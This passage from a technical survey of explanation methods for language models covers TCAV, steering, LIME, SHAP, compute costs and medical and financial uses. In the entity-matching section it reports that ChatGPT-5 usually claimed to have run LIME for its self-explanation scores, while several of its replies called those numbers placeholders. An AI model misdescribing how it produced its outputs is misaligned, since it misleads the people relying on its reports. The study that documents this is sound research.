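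Removing features high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Sets of the same size that ranked high only by the classifier's direction flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%. This comparison is biased towards the shared features because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the same answers. When they ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The result still supports using gradients, as TCAV does, rather than relying on the classifier's accuracy alone.

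TCAV scores can mislead when the CAV represents something other than the intended concept, even though they are computed from the model's gradients. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope-lens artefact, then tested it on images where the artefact often accompanied melanoma. Two CAV-based scores still gave substantial importance to the artefact, which the classifier could not have learned to rely on. Similarly, in text, if most of the negation examples are complaints, the CAV for negation will partly represent complaining, so the examples should also include negations in praise.

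### Adding and removing the direction

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to change the activations by more than a tiny step and watch the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this for the language of the reply in seven decoders, with a direction from principal component analysis instead of a CAV. The same three interventions work with a CAV $v$ of length one:

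$$h_{\text{add}} = h + c\,v, \qquad h_{\text{remove}} = h - \bigl((h - \mu) \cdot v\bigr)\,v, \qquad h_{\text{random}} = h + c\,r .$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\mu$ its average over a set of texts, $c$ the size of the step and $r$ a random direction of length one. Adding the direction tests whether it can change the output, and removing it tests whether the original output depended on it. The random step shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output.

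In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the Chinese direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the replies Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random step of equal length. Very large steps in late layers often produced repetitive or broken text, so an intervention counts as evidence only if the output remains coherent.

The size of the step can also come from the concept classifier. Zhang and colleagues use the shortest step that brings the classifier's probability to a target $p_0$. If the classifier has weights $w$ and constant $b$, this is

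$$c = \frac{\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - b - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

Steering away from toxicity lowered the average toxicity of Llama-2-7b-chat's replies to 1,000 highly toxic prompts from 0.181 to 0.123, or to 0.088 when the CAV came from prompts with checked responses. On the base model, average toxicity fell from 0.415 to 0.349 with the unchecked CAV and to 0.396 with the checked one. Steering changes the classifier's probability by design, so only the change in the replies is evidence that the model uses the direction. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four others, but did not test steering in a random direction.

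A removal test that has little effect is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions. A successful test can also mislead if the direction carried other information too. Changing the concept in the text itself, as Toker and colleagues do, provides a check that doesn't depend on the CAV.

The effect of a direction also varies with the input. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the same direction could promote a concept well in one context and poorly in another, and that linear classifiers often picked directions with little effect on the output. Restricting the classifiers to directions with more influence improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. Someone using a CAV to explain a model's loan decisions should therefore test it on loan applications,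 even if it has already worked on film reviews.

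## Comparing the methods on cost and on shared tasks

TCAV needs gradients, counterfactual search needs an editor and LIME needs thousands of masked texts, so the computation they require is easiest to compare on a single example. The example here is a prompt of 1,000 tokens, divided into 100 units, and a model with 8 billion parameters that answers with a one-token label. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model call takes roughly 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. A data-centre graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate, finishes the call in 0.04 seconds.

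### Counting model calls

The prices below assume an invented rate of $1 per million input tokens.

| Method | Model calls | Operations | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.04 seconds | needs white-box access |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 seconds | $0.10 |
| KernelSHAP, default settings | 2,248 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 minutes | $2.25 |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 minutes | $5.00 |
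| ProxySPEX, $8n\log_2 n$ masks | 5,315 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 minutes | $5.32 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes | $20 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁴³ | 10²¹ years | – |

The KernelSHAP figure uses the SHAP library's documented default of twice the number of units plus 2,048 evaluations. The number of runs can be much higher because the library replaces a missing unit with its values in a background data set and averages the results. With 50 background rows, 2,248 evaluations would become 112,400 runs. Using a single replacement, such as an empty string, avoids these extra runs.

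Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has also kept only ten features by default. In this case, 90 of the 100 units would get a score of zero because the software left them out, whether or not they affected the output. Scoring all the units requires changing that setting.

LIME's calls may be shorter than 1,000 tokens, since it deletes words by default and an average sample lacks about half of them. But the LIME documentation recommends a different setting for classifiers that use word order, as language models do. That setting replaces each removed word with a placeholder, so the texts stay at about full length.

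Gradient methods add a backward pass to each model call, which takes about as much computation as the call itself if it computes gradients only for the input. Admoni and colleagues used 25 steps for Integrated Gradients, equivalent to about 50 model calls, and allowed LIME 500 calls.

A counterfactual search calls the explained model once for each edit it tries, so fifteen edits in each of three rounds take 45 calls. Writing the edits can take far more computation than those calls. If a 70-billion-parameter editor reads and rewrites the whole prompt each time, the 45 edits take as much computation as about 790 calls to the smaller model being explained. An editor that changes only a few marked words avoids most of this.

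TCAV needs a fixed amount of compute per concept and a smaller amount per input. Suppose a user has 100 concept examples, 1,000 random texts and 200 inputs to explain, all 1,000 tokens long. Recording the activations for the examples and random texts takes 1,100 calls, and computing gradients for the 200 inputs takes the equivalent of 400 more. These gradients do not depend on the CAV, so the user can reuse them for all 500 repetitions of the test and for other concepts at the same layer. Each additional concept then requires only 100 more calls, for its own examples.

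Measured times can be much longer than these estimates. CC-SHAP, a test that uses SHAP to compare a model's answer with its written explanation, takes more than four minutes per example, according to Admoni and colleagues. At that rate, testing the 85,000 answers in their collection one after another would have taken about 236 days.

### Memory for attention matrices

Attention rollout needs only one call, but it can run out of memory. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 attention matrices, each with 8,192² entries. In 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, they occupy

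$$8{,}192^2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 137 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or 137 GB, more than a graphics card with 80 GB can hold. Averaging the heads as each layer runs reduces this to 4.3 GB. Rollout can manage with less still by multiplying each layer's averaged matrix into a running product, since it then has to keep only two matrices of 0.13 GB each.

The attention matrices grow with the square of the prompt length. Storing all 1,024 matrices takes about 2 GB for a 1,000-token prompt and would take 550 GB for a 16,384-token prompt. Fast attention software normally avoids storing the full matrices, so rollout usually requires a slower implementation.

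### Batching, caching and long outputs

Batching runs many inputs through the model together, which makes better use of the hardware without reducing the number of operations. LIME and leave-one-out can choose all their masks in advance, so they can run them in large batches. A counterfactual search must wait for each round's results before starting the next.

Caching the computation for the start of a prompt, as AttriBoT does, saves about half the work of leave-one-out. It saves almost nothing for methods that remove each unit with a probability of one half, because on average only one unit comes before the first removed unit, and the model has to recompute everything after that point. Both kinds of method can still reuse the cached computation for fixed instructions at the top of the prompt.

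Long reasoning outputs affect cost more than the choice between LIME and SHAP does. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its label, each call processes 6,000 tokens instead of 1,000, and the model must generate the extra 5,000 one at a time. LIME's 5,000 samples would produce 25 million output tokens, costing $250 at $10 per million. Repeating each sample ten times to reduce random variation would raise that to $2,500, compared with about $50 for leave-one-out with the same repetitions.

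### Self-explanations and post hoc methods for entity matching

Asking the model to explain itself takes only one call. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations are good enough to justify this shortcut. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two shop listings for a camera. The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on seven established benchmarks and on three synthetic data sets that the models could not have seen in training, including a stress test with 210 fields per pair of records.

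In a single reply, each model gave its answer, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. The researchers tried three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. They compared the replies with three post hoc methods designed for this task:

- **LEMON** is a version of LIME that masks or replaces parts of the two records.
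- **CERTA** copies values from other records into one of the pair until the answer changes. A field's score is the share of these changes in which it was involved.
- **MINUN** looks for the shortest series of word edits that turns one record into the other and changes the answer along the way.

To measure fidelity, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked fields or words and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. A smaller area indicates higher fidelity. They also measured the validity of the edited pairs.

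| Measure | Self-explanations | Post hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area, fields | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area, words | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Validity, fields | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1.00 |

For edits to single words, the post hoc and hybrid methods had a validity of 0.67 to 1, and self-explanations generally had lower validity. All differences between self-explanations and post hoc methods were statistically significant, though some were small. The area for ChatGPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning was only 0.048 larger than LEMON's on words.

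Part of the post hoc methods' lead comes from how they work. CERTA runs the model until the answer changes, so its perfect validity on every data set was practically guaranteed. LEMON learns its scores by masking, which helps it in a removal test. CERTA's low area is better evidence, because it replaces values instead of removing them. The F1 score is also an awkward measure of fidelity, since it compares the model's answers with the true labels. When the model was already wrong, a removal that changes its answer raises the F1 score, which counts against the explanation.

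The self-explanations were also unstable. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between scores from two different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. The researchers then asked each model 20 times how it had computed its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME and gave the formula, but several of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama named various procedures, including word-embedding similarity and lexicographic distance.

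The hybrid method, ELLMER, uses self-explanations to narrow down the features that a post hoc method (CERTA, LEMON or MINUN) has to test. It collects the top-ranked features from all three prompts and keeps the ones that appear most often, starting with half the fields or five words. If their total score is too low, it keeps more. Five words have only 32 possible masks, compared with about 137 billion for a pair of records with 37 words.

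ELLMER's fidelity and validity were slightly but significantly lower than those of the full post hoc methods. The abstract reports a saving of up to tenfold, while the results section reports a ten- to hundredfold saving in tokens, so the abstract's lower figure is safer for planning.

However, a shortlist written by the model is a poor starting point for an audit. If the model relies on an applicant's gender but omits it from its self-explanations, ELLMER may never test that field. An auditor can reduce this risk by adding every sensitive field to the shortlist by hand.

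### Comparisons on encoders

LIME performed best in the broadest comparison on encoders, but the study did not measure fidelity. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, applied six methods to five encoders, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to DeBERTa-xlarge. The encoders classified the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. The table shows the results for the largest encoder on film reviews. Grad-CAM is a gradient method from image analysis, and the attention method uses the attention weights directly, without rollout.

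| Method | Agreement with experts | Change after small edits | "Consistency" | Difference between classes | Combined score, reported | Combined score, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.214 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
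| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.037 | −0.97 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The combined score should be the unweighted average of the four measures, with the change after small edits first subtracted from one. The last column applies that formula, and most of the reported scores differ from the results. Grad-CAM falls from 0.70 to 0.25, but LIME ranks first in both the reported and recalculated scores.

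Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each data set, so agreement with them measures plausibility. LIME's agreement score of 0.97 is surprisingly high, because a word counted only if it had the same rank in both lists. In the LIME-LLM experiment, LIME was barely better than chance at picking out the sentiment words that people had marked.

Attention's perfect consistency score is circular, because the measure itself depends on attention weights. It compares two copies of a model trained with different random seeds and tests whether differences in their explanations follow differences in their attention weights. A companion paper, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), describes the measure as alignment with attention patterns.

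Attention also has an advantage in the test of small edits, because the test averages the change in score per word. Attention weights add up to one, so in a review of 200 tokens the average change could not exceed 0.01 even if all the attention moved to different words. None of the four measures tests how the model's output changes when the top-ranked words are removed.

Similarly, Kancharla's small DistilBERT study describes rollout as much faster than SHAP and Integrated Gradients but gives no timings. It also reports that SHAP's scores changed with the input format and background data, but does not measure by how much.

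### When methods disagree

Users often run several methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

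Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement also requires a feature to have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement requires the same sign.

Using log probabilities for "not bad film", leave-one-out gives "not" 2.08 and "bad" 0.69, while the Shapley values are 0.93 and −0.46. Both methods rank "not" first and "bad" second by magnitude, so feature and rank agreement are both 1. Sign agreement is 0.5 because the methods give "bad" opposite signs, though neither is wrong, since they measure different things.

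On real text the disagreement was much worse. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Even two closely related methods, the plain gradient and Gradient × Input, had a feature agreement of only 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random lists. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed far better on images when the units were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests larger units may also help with text, but the image test used a different model and task.

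Newer models give similar results. Admoni and colleagues measured how closely the words that influenced a Llama model's answer matched those that influenced its written explanation. On common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. They then trained the models to write explanations that matched better under one of the methods, but the improvement largely disappeared when they measured it with another.

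The same method can even give inconsistent rankings when it scores different units, such as single words instead of whole fields. In the entity-matching study, the average correlation between CERTA's ranking of fields and the ranking implied by its word scores was between 0.15 and 0.35, depending on the model.

Practitioners have no settled way of resolving conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared.

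A better approach is to give every method the same input units, the same way of removing them and the same model output to explain, then rerun each method with new random seeds. If LIME's results vary between runs as much as they differ from SHAP's, the disagreement is probably due to too few samples.

If the conflict remains, the user can test the disputed units directly. Two units need only four inputs: the full text, the text without the first unit, without the second, and without both. The results show each unit's own effect and any joint effect, which can make it unnecessary to argue over thousands of samples. The user should then repeat the four runs with a second way of removing text.

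Averaging conflicting scores is rarely a good idea, because the mean of a Shapley value and a leave-one-out score has no clear meaning. Reporting both scores and stating what each measures is more useful. Agreement between methods does not prove fidelity, since LIME and SHAP both rely on altered inputs and the same deceptive classifier led both to give misleading explanations.

### The methods side by side

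The call counts below are for the 100-unit prompt. The growth column shows how much more computation a text twice as long needs if the units stay the same size.

| Method | Question | Least access | Calls | Growth when length doubles | Evidence on fidelity | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What changes if this unit goes? | Text outputs | 101 | 4 times | Exact for single removals, by definition | Repeated facts all score near zero |
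| LIME | Which weighted sum best imitates the model near this input? | Text outputs | 5,000 | 2 times, with less accurate scores | Found over 90% of the words that simple classifiers used; weak for large models | Scores depend on kernel width and random seed |
| SHAP | How much of the total change belongs to each unit? | Text outputs | 2,248 | 2.2 times, with less accurate scores | Near the best on GPT-2, worse than random on Mistral 7B | Opposite effects cancel, so an influential word can score zero |
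| ProxySPEX | Which combinations of units matter? | Text outputs | 5,315 | 4.6 times | Predicts masked prompts better than additive scores do | May describe how the model handles damaged text |
| Attention rollout | How much attention leads from each token to the answer position? | Attention weights | 1 | 2 times, with 4 times the memory | Correlations of −0.03 to 0.32 with measured effects in decoders | Favours early tokens |
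| Counterfactuals | Which edit would change the answer? | Text outputs | 45, plus the editor | At least 2 times | One call can confirm each change of answer | The edit may be larger than necessary |
| TCAV | Does a concept raise or lower the score of a class? | Activations and gradients | About 1,500 for 200 texts | 2 times | Matched the errors of abuse classifiers; little evidence on decoders | The examples may define a different concept |
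| Asking the model | What reasons does the model give? | Text outputs | 1 | 2 times | Less faithful than post hoc methods in entity matching | Plausible reasons that did not affect the answer |

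## Use in healthcare

Papers on explainable AI in medicine often mix two practices. In one, a language model reads clinical text or answers a medical question, and someone uses LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals to find out what the answer depended on. In the other, a smaller model trained on tables of measurements makes a prediction, SHAP explains it, and a language model turns the SHAP values into prose. Only the first tests these methods on language models. The second adds a source of error, because the prose may not match the SHAP values.

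### LIME on posts about depression

Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, built two classifiers to detect signs of depression in Reddit posts by averaging the probabilities from four encoders, including DistilBERT and DeBERTa. One classifier labels eight emotions, such as hopelessness and suicidal intent, and the other grades severity on four levels. The output is meant to help a trained reviewer decide which posts need attention, and is not a diagnosis.

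For each explanation, LIME ran the classifier on 5,000 to 10,000 masked copies of the post. At about 50 milliseconds per copy, that takes four to eight minutes unless the copies run in batches. To measure fidelity, Islam and colleagues removed the top-ranked words one after another and averaged the fall in probability:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k)\bigr].$$

This is comprehensiveness averaged over the first $K$ words. They also ran LIME five times on each post to see how much the explanation changed.

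| Measure | Emotions | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, up to 5 words masked | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Average fall, up to 10 words masked | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Average fall, up to 10 words deleted | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average fall, up to 10 words replaced by an "unknown" token | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Overlap of the top ten words between runs | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Rank correlation between runs (Kendall's τ) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

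The posts in the emotion data average about 120 words, so a fall of 0.25 from masking at most ten words looks substantial. Islam and colleagues take it as evidence of a "clear causal link" between the highlighted words and the predictions, but they did not report the effect of removing ten random words or compare LIME with another method. The falls were similar under deletion and "unknown" tokens, which is mildly reassuring because LIME had used neither to compute its scores.

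The overlap is the number of words two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. A value of 0.66 means two runs agree on about eight of their top ten words. For the rarer emotions, including suicidal intent, the overlap was 0.61. Explanations were also less faithful and less stable when people expressed distress indirectly, as in "nothing makes sense", and a reviewer may need the most help with such posts.

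Results from Reddit may not carry over to clinical notes, which contain many negated findings. For example, deleting "no" from "no chest pain" turns an absent symptom into a present one.

Checking explanations against medical knowledge cannot replace a fidelity test. The opinion article *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) suggests that a faithfulness measure might check whether a model's reason for recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. This would show whether the reason is medically sound, but the model could still have chosen the drug because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt and then given the textbook reason.

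### Counterfactuals for medical exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested whether language models could produce counterfactuals for their own medical answers. It used 150 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the target was the first listed option that differed from the model's answer. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, then answer the edited question. An edit was valid only if the model chose the target and the change was plausible and small.

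One question asked for the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kg. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, correctly answered 1,500 units. To change the answer to the target of 3,000 units, it doubled the patient's weight in the question, which is a valid counterfactual because the dose is proportional to weight. In a question about a man with inflamed bowels, GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female to try to change the expected biopsy finding. The automated judge gave this edit full marks for plausibility, but the model's answer stayed the same.

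| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answers changed by demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. Of the failures, 57% did not move the answer to the target, 26% changed too much of the case, and 15% asserted the target answer without changing the clinical facts to support it.

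The test required an edit that led to an arbitrary option from the list, which is harder than finding any edit that changes the answer. Some options may have no small, realistic edit that leads to them, so some failures may reflect an impossible request. The large gap between MedGemma and the DeepSeek model, which had similar accuracy, still suggests a real difference in ability. No clinician checked the plausibility ratings, and GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, supplied 837 of the 900 ratings.

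The last column of the table comes from a second test, which put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question. Purkayastha and colleagues tried six combinations of race and sex and report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. This conflicts with the table, where the six models' rates average 36%. Each model accounts for 900 of the comparisons, so that average should also be 20.3%.

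Neither figure shows that race or sex caused the changes. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the study doesn't report how often an answer changed when the same question was repeated. The added phrases also contradicted some cases. One prompt described the patient as a 45-year-old white man and, in the same sentence, as a 25-year-old woman. When MedGemma changed its diagnosis on that prompt, the automated judge flagged a possible stereotype about white men, but the contradictory sentence is at least as likely a cause. A paraphrase of similar size, the control that Yang and colleagues used, would have helped separate these explanations.

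### Turning SHAP values into prose

In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write reports for intensive care. XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, estimated each patient's risk of dying in the unit, and SHAP calculated how much each of the patient's measurements contributed to the estimate. GPT-4o then interpreted the risk factors and recommended examinations, treatment and follow-up.

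Six clinicians, including doctors and nurses, scored 90 reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the same reports, and its scores agreed closely with the clinicians'. Yeh and colleagues therefore used only the model to score the 1,080 reports in the main comparison, which came from 120 intensive-care admissions. The table shows the average scores.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Five-turn conversation |
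|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 68.4 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Measurements and predicted risk | 68.8 | 73.1 | 89.6 |
| Measurements, predicted risk and SHAP values | 69.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the SHAP values to the predicted risk raised the score by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. Replacing the simple prompt with the conversation raised it by about 20 points, even without SHAP values. The close agreement between Claude and the clinicians is weak evidence for differences of a point or two, because the 90 reports came from the same three prompts and a judge could match the clinicians well just by recognising which prompt had produced the better reports.

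The scale measures how good the report is, and a good report does not have to match the SHAP values. GPT-4o also saw the patient's measurements, so it could use general medical knowledge to call an abnormal value dangerous even if the risk model had given that value little weight.

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for heart-rhythm disorders. Its classifier uses 40 features of the heartbeat. The language model's prompt contains the classifier's predicted label and confidence, the SHAP baseline and only the features with the largest SHAP values, along with an instruction to use nothing else. Eleven of the 12 cardiologists in the user study said the explanations increased their trust.

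Leaving the smaller SHAP values out of the prompt can change the report's message. Suppose the prompt lists five features whose scores add up to +1.0 and omits 35 others that each score −0.02. The full total is +0.3, but the report would describe a rise of 1.0 and mention none of the features that lowered the total. Adding a line such as "all other features: −0.7" would prevent this.

The wording can also turn a statement about the model into a claim about the patient. "High creatinine raised the model's estimate" may become "high creatinine is increasing this patient's risk of death", a causal claim that SHAP cannot support. Language models may also add material. In a sample case from Yeh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini named the same main risk factors, but GPT-5 mini added possible causes and alternative diagnoses. These additions may be useful to a doctor, but they do not explain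 the risk model, so the report should label them separately.

Software can check whether the report lists the right features in the right order, with the correct positive or negative signs. A stronger test is to alter the SHAP values for the same patient and generate the report again. If the text hardly changes, the language model is probably relying on medical knowledge from its training.

### What clinicians prefer and what they trust

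Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed each participant a random forest's prediction, based on seven laboratory values, that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The prediction came with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule from Anchors, a method that identifies conditions under which the model makes a given prediction.

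| Response | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| People who spoke positively about its effect on trust | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| People who were confused about its meaning | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mostly because the chart was quick to read. But counterfactuals did just as well on trust, and seven people were unsure at first what the SHAP chart meant. Ten people said that SHAP matched their own clinical judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most important value, and it ranked highest in the chart. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible to clinicians, but it doesn't show that the explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

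Six people misread the three counterfactuals as successive measurements of one patient. Others worried about how doctors might act on them. A cardiologist called the sodium level in one counterfactual "incompatible with life", and another participant noted that doctors cannot lower NT-proBNP directly. Restricting the search to safe values that treatment can change would solve both problems. It would not address the warning that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion, because a change that lowers the model's estimate does not necessarily help the patient.

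The Anchors rule used only two laboratory values and covered every risk from 67% to 100%. Ten people said they learned little from it, although some liked it for a quick overview or a letter to a general practitioner. Eight of the 15 wanted to combine methods, typically with SHAP on the first screen and counterfactuals available for doubtful cases.

Trust can also depend on the task. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests treatments from patients' questionnaires. The psychologists valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each suggestion. They would trust it for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, if it flagged suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing data on the model's performance, which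 an explanation of a single prediction cannot provide.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

An explanation that people like and trust can still lead them to accept a wrong prediction. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, ten past COVID-19 cases each. For every case, they showed a prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital, with three explanations. One came from a Bayesian network, a model built from explicit probabilities. The other two, SHAP values and a small decision tree from AraucanaXAI, explained a separate black-box model.

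SHAP was the overall favourite, chosen in 72% of responses from infectious-disease specialists but only 44% from emergency doctors. One emergency doctor who thought aloud during the survey said the decision tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in mind. Bergomi and colleagues also report that SHAP had perfect fidelity because it reproduced the black-box model's label in all 50 cases. SHAP achieves this automatically because its values are designed to add up to the model's output.

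The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though half were wrong by design. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, so their final answers could have been right in at most 64% of cases. An answer counted as right if it matched the decision the hospital made during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best one.

The study cannot show that the explanations caused this. The doctors saw all three explanations with every case, never the prediction alone, and did not record their own decision first. They also saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up their trust. The three doctors familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of the predictions, less often than the others, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

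Haas and colleagues describe another study, which compared radiologists who saw heat maps with radiologists who used a system without explanations. Those who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses but overruled the system's wrong outputs less often. Both can happen if the system is usually right.

Suppose that explanations raise the share of correct outputs that doctors accept from 80% to 95%, but lower the share of wrong outputs that they reject from 50% to 30%. For a yes-or-no decision, the doctors' accuracy changes as follows:

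| System's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy without explanations | Doctors' accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

The same explanations help when the model's output is right and do harm when it is wrong. A trial should therefore report separately how often doctors accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, and it should include errors at the rate expected in practice.

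Haas and colleagues note that a system generally needs approval as a medical device before it can be tested in live care, and that developers must already have shown it is transparent to get that approval. A hospital could start earlier by testing the system on past cases. It could ask doctors for a decision before and after they see the prediction, and also show an explanation to a randomly chosen half of them.

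## Use in finance

In finance, the output to explain may be a refused loan, a fraud score or a language model's reading of a company report. Gradient-boosted trees dominate credit benchmarks, and according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), explaining such models with SHAP or LIME is now close to a default in credit risk management. Researchers now also use language models to turn the SHAP or LIME scores into prose. A SHAP chart for a loan or a fraud alert may therefore describe a tree model, even when a language model wrote the text beside it.

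### Shapley values for company filings

US-listed companies describe the main threats to their business in the "risk factors" section of their annual report, Form 10-K. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk in this section from 0 to 10, then divided the rating among the section's headings. For S&P 500 companies, the section averages 13.5 pages but only five headings, so an exact Shapley calculation needs $2^5 = 32$ ratings.

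Financial knowledge informs the choice of headings, which analysts already use, and the conditions that the scores should meet. For example, if replacing neutral wording with "strong" never lowers the output, regardless of the surrounding text, "strong" should not get a negative score. If long payment delays always add more risk than short ones, they should get a larger score. Chen and Guo prove that Shapley values computed against a fixed baseline text meet these conditions. This follows because a Shapley value is an average of changes in output, and an inequality that holds for every change also holds for their average. The conditions apply only if the model behaves as expected, so they don't show that it handles financial text correctly.

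Shapley values can help explain why a model misclassifies a text. BART-Large-MNLI, an older text classifier, gave a description of the hedge fund Voleon a 64% probability of being about a technology company and a 14% probability of being about a financial one. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability, while "quantitative investment management" added 0.11 to the finance probability. GPT-5.2 gave finance a 65% probability, and "quantitative investment management" added 0.36 to it.

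For the filings, Chen and Guo averaged 30 runs. They also sorted two banks' risks under common headings to compare them:

| Heading | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Wells Fargo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rates and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Operations and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Regulation and law | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Strategy and external events | 0.64 | 0.69 |
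| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

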